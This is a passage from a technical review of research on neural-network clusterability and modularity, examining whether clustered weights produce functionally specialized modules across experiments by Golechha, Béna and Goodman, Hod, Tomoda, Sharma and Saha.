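The claim that clustering makes circuits smaller has better support. For each image class, Golechha and colleagues repeatedly removed weights that didn't contribute to recognizing it, and called the remaining share of the network's weights the *effective circuit size*. On CIFAR-10, circuits in the unclustered network were 33% to 90% larger than those in the clustered one. The average was 61%, which means clustering made the circuits a little over a third smaller. On MNIST, the unclustered circuits were 8% to 68% larger, with an average of about 38%.

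This is a consistent result, with smaller circuits for all ten kinds of object and all ten digits.

It is less clear that the network found a simpler way to recognize the classes. As noted earlier, the loss of penalized weights could explain the whole difference on CIFAR-10 only if the clustered circuits had fewer than about 5,000 weights. The charts in the 2024 paper show that they are well under that limit, since no circuit takes up more than about 1% of the network, or roughly 2,700 weights. No class can therefore have lost more than about 1,300 weights, less than half of the 3,072 that the objective penalizes.

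Counting each circuit's weights layer by layer would show which explanation is right. If the circuits also lost weights in the large, unscored matrix that precedes the clustered one, the network must have reorganized. If they lost weights only in the clustered matrix, the result follows almost directly from the penalty.

The 2024 paper reports an average of 61.25%. The 2025 versions report exactly the same number, although the objective and the method of choosing clusters had changed, so it almost certainly comes from the original networks. The papers also give only one value per class and don't show how much it varies between training runs.

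The February version adds a theoretical argument that clustering simplifies a network, but the argument contains a counting error. A ReLU network is linear across any region of inputs that activate the same neurons, so the number of possible on/off patterns limits how complicated its function can be. For a layer divided into independent blocks, the paper adds the numbers of patterns in each block when it should multiply them, because any pattern in one block can occur with any pattern in another. Two blocks of two neurons have 4 · 4 = 16 combined patterns, not 4 + 4 = 8, and four undivided neurons also have 16. Clustering may still simplify a network by removing weights, but not by reducing the number of possible patterns.

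### Related training methods

Rossigneux and Haroun tried the objective of Golechha and colleagues on a larger problem, as a baseline for their own method. They used ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and a network with three hidden fully connected layers of 512 neurons. Training on $C$ reduced accuracy, and the clusters didn't take on meaningful roles. This suggests that the loss in accuracy, which was small on MNIST and CIFAR-10, is larger on harder tasks.

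They measured specialization by the mutual information between an image's class and the cluster that responded most strongly to it. This suits their own method, which trains clusters to compete for images. Training on $C$ does not push clusters to respond weakly to any image, so the clusters could contribute different things and still score poorly. The negative result is therefore weaker evidence than an ablation would be, but it comes from a separate group and agrees with the July 2025 conclusion.

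Other researchers encourage modular weights without rewarding a clusterability score. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* assumes that neurons are noisy and derives a penalty that multiplies the squared size of each neuron's outgoing weights by the size of its activation. The penalty doesn't measure clustering, so a good clusterability score after training is more informative than if the network had been trained to achieve it.

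However, rescaling can still change the score. Multiplying a neuron's activation by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ divides the penalty by $c$, because the weights are squared and the activation isn't. Unless something else fixes the scale, training can lower the penalty this way without changing the network's function, and the n-cut may change as a side effect.

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) places the neurons of reinforcement-learning networks in space and penalizes longer connections more heavily. The method also moves neurons during training so that the most important connections can become short. Both the distance penalty and the moves made the modules in the weights more isolated, but only the penalty brought those modules closer to the groups of neurons whose activations were correlated.

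### Which degenerate solutions remain possible

The main experiments exclude different degenerate solutions, partly by design and partly by luck.

| Experiment | Rescaling | Tiny or dead clusters | Signals that bypass the score | Separate functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue penalty | Normalization blocks it, except through biases | Possible; no cluster sizes | Possible through biases | No test |
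| Random tags | Training doesn't reward it | Unlikely at the start; no final sizes | Training doesn't reward them | No test |
| $C$ in image classifiers | Possible; no normalization | Several clusters affect accuracy | No biases, but most layers are unscored | No more than in ordinary networks |
| $C$ in language models | Limited | Clusters similarly useful | Possible through attention and normalization | No more than in ordinary networks |

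The random-tags method never rewards a score during training, so the network gains nothing from rescaling weights, detaching neurons or hiding signals. Its good n-cut reflects real sparsity between groups of neurons. But the pattern of that sparsity was chosen at random, which makes this the clearest example of how little such sparsity reveals about function.

The other methods train networks partly to improve the score, so the missing checks matter more. For the eigenvalue penalty, the most important missing checks are measuring the volume of each cluster and ablating the larger clusters. For the image classifiers trained on $C$, the most important check is the recalculation with normalized weights suggested earlier.

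None of these checks could restore the claim of added specialization. But if some of the high scores were spurious, the negative result would show only that spurious clusters don't specialize, and leave open whether clusters with genuinely weak connections do. The language models are more informative because rescaling can't explain most of their rise in $C$.

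## Experiments that compare structure with function directly

When clusters fail to specialize after training on a clusterability score, they may never have been properly separate. Researchers can rule this out by building a network without most of the connections between two groups of neurons, so that the groups really are separate.

### Two sub-networks that need to share one bit

Béna and Goodman (2021) took this approach in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*. They built a recurrent network from two sub-networks of 100 neurons each. At each time step, the neurons receive the input and each other's activity from the previous step. All neurons within a sub-network connect to each other. Between the sub-networks, only a fraction $p$ of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction exists.

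Each sub-network receives its own handwritten digit for five time steps. The correct answer is one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit if not. Each sub-network has its own output layer, and the answer comes from the layer with the largest output value, so the sub-networks can't exchange information at the output. A sub-network has to recognize its own digit but needs only one bit about the other, whether it is odd or even. Separate structure should lead to separate functions in this task if it does so anywhere.

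With $N$ neurons in each sub-network, there are $2N^2$ connections inside the sub-networks and $2pN^2$ between them. The share inside is therefore $1/(1+p)$, and by chance it would be one half:

$$Q=\frac{1}{1+p}-\frac12=\frac12\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

| $p$ | Connections in each direction | Share of all connections that cross | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.176 | 1,765 | 15% | 0.35 |
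| 0.111 | 1,111 | 10% | 0.40 |
| 0.010 | 101 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.4999 |

This version of $Q$ counts connections and ignores the size of their weights.

### Three measures of specialization

The task never requires the network to output a particular digit's identity, so its outputs don't show which sub-network recognizes which digit. Béna and Goodman used three indirect measures instead.

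For the retrained readout, they inserted a bottleneck of five neurons between each sub-network and its output layer. After training the network on the task, they froze it and retrained only the bottleneck-to-output weights to recognize either the sub-network's own digit or the other one. A specialized sub-network should allow high accuracy only for its own digit.

The weight-mask method searches the frozen network for the 5% of weights that best recognize a given digit when all the others are set to zero. It then measures the share of these weights in each sub-network.

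The correlation measure compares a sub-network's activity on pairs of examples that share one digit. If a sub-network responds only to its own digit, its activity should be similar whenever that digit is the same, whatever the other digit is.

Each measure gives a number $M_{\text{own}}$ for the sub-network's own digit and $M_{\text{other}}$ for the other digit. Specialization is then

$$\frac{M_{\text{own}}-M_{\text{other}}}{M_{\text{own}}+M_{\text{other}}}$$

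The measure is 0 if the sub-network is equally involved with both digits and 1 if it is involved only with its own. For the retrained readout, the maximum is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82, because guessing among ten digits is right 10% of the time.

All three measures rose with $Q$, but the retrained readout and the correlation measure did so only above $Q=0.49$, near the maximum of 0.50. The weight mask measure rose from the start, but only slightly until about $Q=0.40$. At $Q=0.35$, the sub-networks showed little or no specialization, even though 85% of all connections were inside them.

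The threshold may be so extreme because 100 connections are enough to send the activity of all 100 neurons to the other sub-network, one neuron per connection. That number of connections corresponds to $p=0.01$ and $Q=0.49$, where two of the measures start to rise. In larger networks the threshold would be even closer to the maximum, because copying every neuron's activity takes only $N$ connections while the number of internal connections grows with $N^2$. With 1,000 neurons in each sub-network, it would be $Q=0.499$. A score based on the share of connections that cross between sub-networks can therefore be close to its maximum even when there are enough of them to copy every neuron's activity.

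### When modules do specialize

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) repeated and extended the experiment, mostly with smaller modules. With 25 neurons per module, specialization was still weak at $Q$ above 0.4 and rose sharply only near the maximum $Q$.

They replaced the weight mask with an ablation measure. They trained a new readout to recognize the digits from the activity of both modules, then silenced one module and recorded which digit was recognized less accurately. They also corrected every measure for chance. For example, if a readout recognizes digit 0 from module 0 with 91% accuracy and digit 1 with 28%, these values become 0.9 and 0.2 on a scale where guessing is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1, a difference of 0.7. If module 1 shows the same difference in favor of digit 1, the network scores 0.7. If both modules show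 the same difference in favor of the same digit, it scores 0.

The most specialized of these small networks were not very good at the task. With the sparsest connections, accuracy was only about 60%, which Béna and Goodman describe as slightly above chance. A network that recognized both digits perfectly but picked one at random to output would be right 55% of the time, assuming the digits are independent and match in a tenth of pairs. These modules were separate partly because they had hardly learned to work together. But the larger networks from 2021 performed well at every level of sparsity, so networks can specialize and still do the task well.

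Béna and Goodman also varied the task and the architecture, and found that specialization depends on other conditions, including whether the task has separable features. Specialization disappeared when they made the two digits match more often, since recognizing one digit then reveals a lot about the other. The modules specialized more when they received letters from two different sets instead of digits from the same set.

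Scarce resources also increased specialization, but which resource mattered most depended on the inputs. When each module received only its own digit, the number of connections between modules mattered most. When both modules received both digits, the number of neurons mattered most, and modules specialized when one module was too small to recognize both digits. Image classifiers usually resemble the second case, because most clusters can receive information from the whole image. But neither the n-cut nor $Q$ measures whether a cluster has spare capacity. A large network could have well-separated clusters that all learn the same things.

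Modules also specialized more when they fed into a shared output layer than when they competed to give the answer. In competition, one module often determined most of the answers, especially when there were many connections between the modules. Measures of balance based on neurons or volume would not detect this difference in function, because the two modules were equal in size and connections.

Specialization also changed over time within a single run. With many connections, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate. When the inputs were noisy, it kept falling, because each time step brought new information to share. When only one digit was visible, both modules began to specialize in it. Because the weights stay fixed throughout a run, no score computed from them can describe how specialized a module is at a given moment.

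These experiments show that moderately separate structure isn't enough to produce separate functions, even in a task that suits them. They don't show how much separation a realistic network would need. The networks are tiny and have only two modules, which need to share just one bit to do the task. Béna and Goodman suggested in 2021 that this small requirement could be why specialization appeared only at extreme sparsity.

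### Clusters compared with random groups

In ordinary networks nobody fixes the modules in advance, so an algorithm has to find them. Hod and colleagues tested whether the clusters found in image classifiers are functionally special, using clusters from both the weight graph and the graph of correlated activations. They formed 16 clusters, or 32 in ImageNet networks, and divided each by layer. They compared each part with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Matching size and layer is necessary because large groups matter more than small ones, and some layers matter more than others.

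A group is *important* if switching it off lowers accuracy a lot. A group is *coherent* if its neurons are involved with the same thing. Hod and colleagues measured coherence in several ways. They measured how much the drop in accuracy varies between classes when the group is switched off. They also used optimization to find the image that most strongly excites the whole group. If one image can excite all the neurons, they probably respond to related features.

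To summarize a network, they ranked each part among its random groups, expressed the ranks as fractions, and averaged the negative logarithms of those fractions. This *Fisher statistic* is 0.98 if the clusters are no different from random groups. A part that ranks first among 20 contributes 3.69, and one that ranks last contributes 0.03. If a third of the parts ranked first and the rest ranked last, the statistic would be 1.25, even though most parts were less important than random groups. Hod and colleagues therefore also report an effect measure, the average of $2x/(x+\mu)$, where $x$ is the part's value and $\mu$ is the average for its random groups. It is above 1 if the typical part has a higher value than the average for its random groups.

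The table gives their results for clusters that span the whole network. The last two columns are Fisher statistics.

| Network | Graph | Importance: Fisher | Importance: effect | Uneven damage to classes | Response to one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | Weights | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 1.32 |
| MLP, MNIST | Activations | 1.46 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | Weights | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
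| Small CNN, MNIST | Activations | 1.73 | 1.08 | 0.70 | 1.09 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 1.50 | 0.68 | 2.12 | 1.46 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Activations | 1.40 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 2.34 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Weights | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 1.72 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Activations | 1.89 | 1.13 | 0.63 | 1.82 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Weights | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.13 | – |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Activations | 1.30 | 0.98 | 0.92 | – |

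Every network had more parts of high importance than chance would produce. But in six of the ten rows, the typical part was less important than random groups. Clustering by weights worked about as well as clustering by activations, which is encouraging for the weight graph because it requires no data.

The clusters generally did not correspond to classes. In the VGG trained on CIFAR-10, the typical cluster was much less class-specific than random groups, with an effect measure for uneven damage of only 0.41, although the network's statistic of 2.12 seems to make it an exception. In VGG-16, ablating a cluster did more damage than ablating a random group, but the damage was spread more evenly across classes. If clusters have separate functions in these networks, they probably don't recognize individual classes, which is what Golechha and colleagues looked for in their ablations.

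Dead neurons could explain why a few clusters are very important and many are not. If clustering separates working channels from nearly dead ones, the clusters of working channels will be more important than random groups of the same size, and the clusters of nearly dead channels will be less important. The results for VGG fit this explanation. The effect measure for importance was 0.68 with weight decay and dropout, which can leave channels almost unused, and 1.03 without them. A comparison with random groups of the same volume, not just the same size, would test this explanation.

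Near-copies of neurons are another possible explanation, because a group of copies is coherent without performing a distinct job. Hod and colleagues argue that copies are not the full explanation, partly because networks trained without dropout should have fewer of them but often scored higher. The evidence on importance is mixed. Without regularization, the Fisher statistic rose for activation-based clusters but fell from 1.50 to 1.27 for weight-based ones. The paper has no usable evidence on responses to optimized images, because all 16 values it prints for the unregularized networks are identical to those in its table of ablation results. Someone probably copied them by mistake.

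Hod and colleagues also ran part of a check that was missing from Filan and colleagues' experiments on pairs of digits. They trained MLPs on the same kind of sums, clustered the neurons and visualized which pixels each first-layer cluster responded to. Almost all clusters responded mainly to one half of the image, and random groups of neurons were less selective. This is good evidence that clusters can match a natural division of a task, but it covers only the first layer, and nobody switched off the clusters for one digit to see whether the network could still read the other.

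*Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2022 follow-up by Casper, Hod and colleagues, describes image classifiers as "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". The results above don't support a description that strong. Béna and Goodman cite both papers for a different point, that functions can separate without modular structure. Neither reading establishes that networks with better scores, meaning lower n-cuts, have more specialized clusters. To test that, researchers would have to compare specialization across many networks with different n-cuts.

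### Rewarding separate activity instead of separate weights

Tomoda and colleagues reversed the usual order by training with an objective that rewarded two groups of neurons for having independent activity, then observing what happened to the weights. A recurrent network had to remember two independent bits in one task and separate a mixture of two chaotic signals in the other.

To estimate the mutual information between the groups, they train a second network $T$ to distinguish pairs of activity patterns that occurred together from mismatched pairs. The estimate is

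$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{together}}[T]-\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}\big[e^{T}\big]$$

In theory, the best possible $T$ gives the exact value, and any other $T$ gives a lower one. The main network can therefore lower its penalty by making the groups depend on each other in ways that $T$ fails to detect, a loophole similar to those in clusterability training.

The trained networks performed well. Their correlation patterns showed clear functional modularity, but their weights showed only moderate structural modularity. The functional division also appeared earlier in training than the structural one, so a weight-based score would have understated the functional separation, especially early on.

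Tomoda and colleagues infer that functional specialization probably drives the reorganization of weights. The timing is weak evidence for this as a general rule, because their objective rewards independent activity directly and affects the weights only indirectly, so the activity was likely to separate before the weights.

### Signals that take several steps

In *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation in Neural Networks*, Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026) propose an explanation for the gap between structure and function. A clusterability score measures single connections, while a recurrent network computes through chains of connections, or *walks*. They argue that separate structure leads to separate functions only if the walks also stay within modules.

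They suggest testing this on networks with different levels of modularity but leave it to future work. A rough calculation for the 2021 networks of Béna and Goodman supports the idea. Information from the first of the five time steps passes through the recurrent connections four times. If all connections count equally, the share of four-step walks that end in the other sub-network is

$$\frac{1-(2Q)^4}{2}$$

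At $Q=0.35$, 15% of connections cross, but 38% of these walks end on the other side. The share of walks that do so is 30% at $Q=0.40$ and 4% at $Q=0.49$. This matches the range of $Q$ in which specialization appeared, although the calculation ignores the sizes and signs of the weights.

Signs can also have the opposite effect and keep functions separate when single connections look thoroughly mixed. Take two neurons without a ReLU:

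$$h_1=x_1+x_2,\qquad h_2=x_1-x_2$$

$$y_1=\tfrac12(h_1+h_2)=x_1,\qquad y_2=\tfrac12(h_1-h_2)=x_2$$

Each output depends on only one input, because the contributions from the other input cancel. But within each matrix all weights have the same size, so the n-cut for two clusters is 1, no better than chance. Path strengths based on absolute values would also miss the separation, while adding up the walks with their signs reveals it.

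Sharma and colleagues computed such signed sums for recurrent networks with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and 16 outputs. The inputs came in four groups, and the networks had to average each group or combine the averages by subtraction, addition or multiplication. The sum over walks from inputs to outputs had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 with the ideal solution, compared with only 0.03 to 0.24 for the weights between hidden neurons.

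The second set of numbers doesn't show that clustering the weights would have failed. Hidden neurons, unlike the inputs and outputs, have no natural order. Even if the hidden weights formed four perfect clusters, they would match the ideal solution poorly unless the neurons in each cluster happened to be in the right positions. A clustering algorithm doesn't depend on the order of the neurons, so running one on the full weight graph would be a fairer comparison.

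Sharma and colleagues also used the walks as a training penalty. The best networks trained this way had larger weights than networks trained with an ordinary L1 penalty, but weaker walks and lower test error. The researchers didn't normalize the weights by their largest eigenvalue in the penalty, because the network could then have lowered the penalty just by increasing that eigenvalue. The network can still lower the penalty another way, because the penalty adds up walks of different lengths before taking absolute values, so a positive walk of one length can cancel a negative walk of another. These walks carry inputs from different time steps, so the output can still depend on both inputs even when the walks cancel in the penalty.

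### Functions that don't follow neurons

The two-neuron example also shows why clusters of neurons may be the wrong units to test. Switching off either $h_1$ or $h_2$ damages both outputs. But removing the combination $h_1+h_2$ sets $y_1$ to zero and leaves $y_2$ intact, and removing $h_1-h_2$ does the reverse.

Saha and colleagues search for such combinations in trained networks. They divide the activity into one part for each of two tasks and a remainder, using three increasingly flexible methods. The first assigns whole neurons to tasks, the second allows rotations, and the third allows any invertible linear transformation that keeps the distortion of distances within a limit. They then set one part to zero at every time step and measure accuracy on both tasks.

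Their index of double dissociation is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended ones. Suppose removing part A lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on task A and 10 on task B, and removing part B lowers it by 50 on task B and 20 on task A. The index is then 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. Negative results count as 0.

The recurrent networks had learned 11 tasks, and the researchers tested a pair that shared no computation. In the tanh networks, choosing whole neurons by their activity gave an index of 0.00, and choosing them by a search gave only 0.08. Rotations reached 0.37, compared with the earlier figure of 0.47 for linear transformations. With softplus neurons, a smooth version of ReLU, whole neurons scored 0.59. Clusters of neurons may therefore be reasonable units in ReLU-like networks but poor ones in tanh networks.

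The evidence for vision and language models is weaker. The paper's abstract refers to ablation for these models too, but the experiments measured retrieval. For example, the researchers checked whether images with similar activity in the "style" part shared an artistic style. In one vision model, an image's neighbours in the style part were 16 times as likely to share its style as its neighbours in the content part. With whole neurons, the ratio was 1.1. This shows that the model represents style separably, but not that it can still recognize objects when the style part is removed. Saha and colleagues name tests of this kind as a next step.

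They did not measure the clusterability of any weights, so their results can't show how often a weight-based score misses separable functions.

### How functional tests can mislead

Functional tests can also mislead. Béna and Goodman warn that even double dissociations can do so when researchers damage only one part at a time. One reason is that ablation puts a network into states that never occur in normal use. In the earlier example of an always-on neuron with a large bias, setting the neuron to zero shifts the result by about 141, although the signal it carries is never larger than 1. Its cluster would seem essential because the ablation removed a constant.

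Setting neurons to their average activity removes their signal but keeps their constant contribution to the network. When this is done to a whole cluster, however, the averages may form a combination that no input produces. Using the cluster's activity from another input avoids this, though that activity may still conflict with the rest of the network. A conclusion that depends on which method is used isn't safe. Hod and colleagues set the weights of each group to zero, so part of the importance they measured may come from losing the constant contribution. Their random groups control for this only if the clusters don't contain neurons with unusually large average activity.

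Retrained readouts have the opposite weakness, because they can extract information that the network never uses. Béna and Goodman found that retraining a full output layer gave excellent accuracy even when the recurrent weights were random and untrained. The activity still contained so much of the image that the new layer could learn the task by itself, so they added the bottleneck of five neurons.

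The problem also affects how to interpret their main result. If a module receives traces of the other module's digit but doesn't use them, a retrained readout may still detect them, and the module will look less specialized than it is. The correlation measure also responds to traces that have no effect on the answer. These two measures stayed low until $Q=0.49$, whereas the weight mask measure rose earlier. The 2025 ablation measure also uses a newly trained readout, so it doesn't show what the original output layer would do without the module. Measuring untrained networks with the same connections would show how much of the apparent overlap comes from unused traces. Béna and Goodman made a similar comparison for the weight masks and confirmed that masks worked substantially better on trained networks than on random ones.

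Tests based on optimized images can have the same scaling problem as weight-based scores. Hod and colleagues add up the sizes of the neurons' pre-ReLU activations. Rescaling can make a neuron's pre-ReLU activation ten times as large without changing the network's function. A cluster of neurons with large incoming weights can therefore score as coherent even if its neurons respond to unrelated features. Dividing each neuron's pre-ReLU activation by its standard deviation over real images would prevent this.
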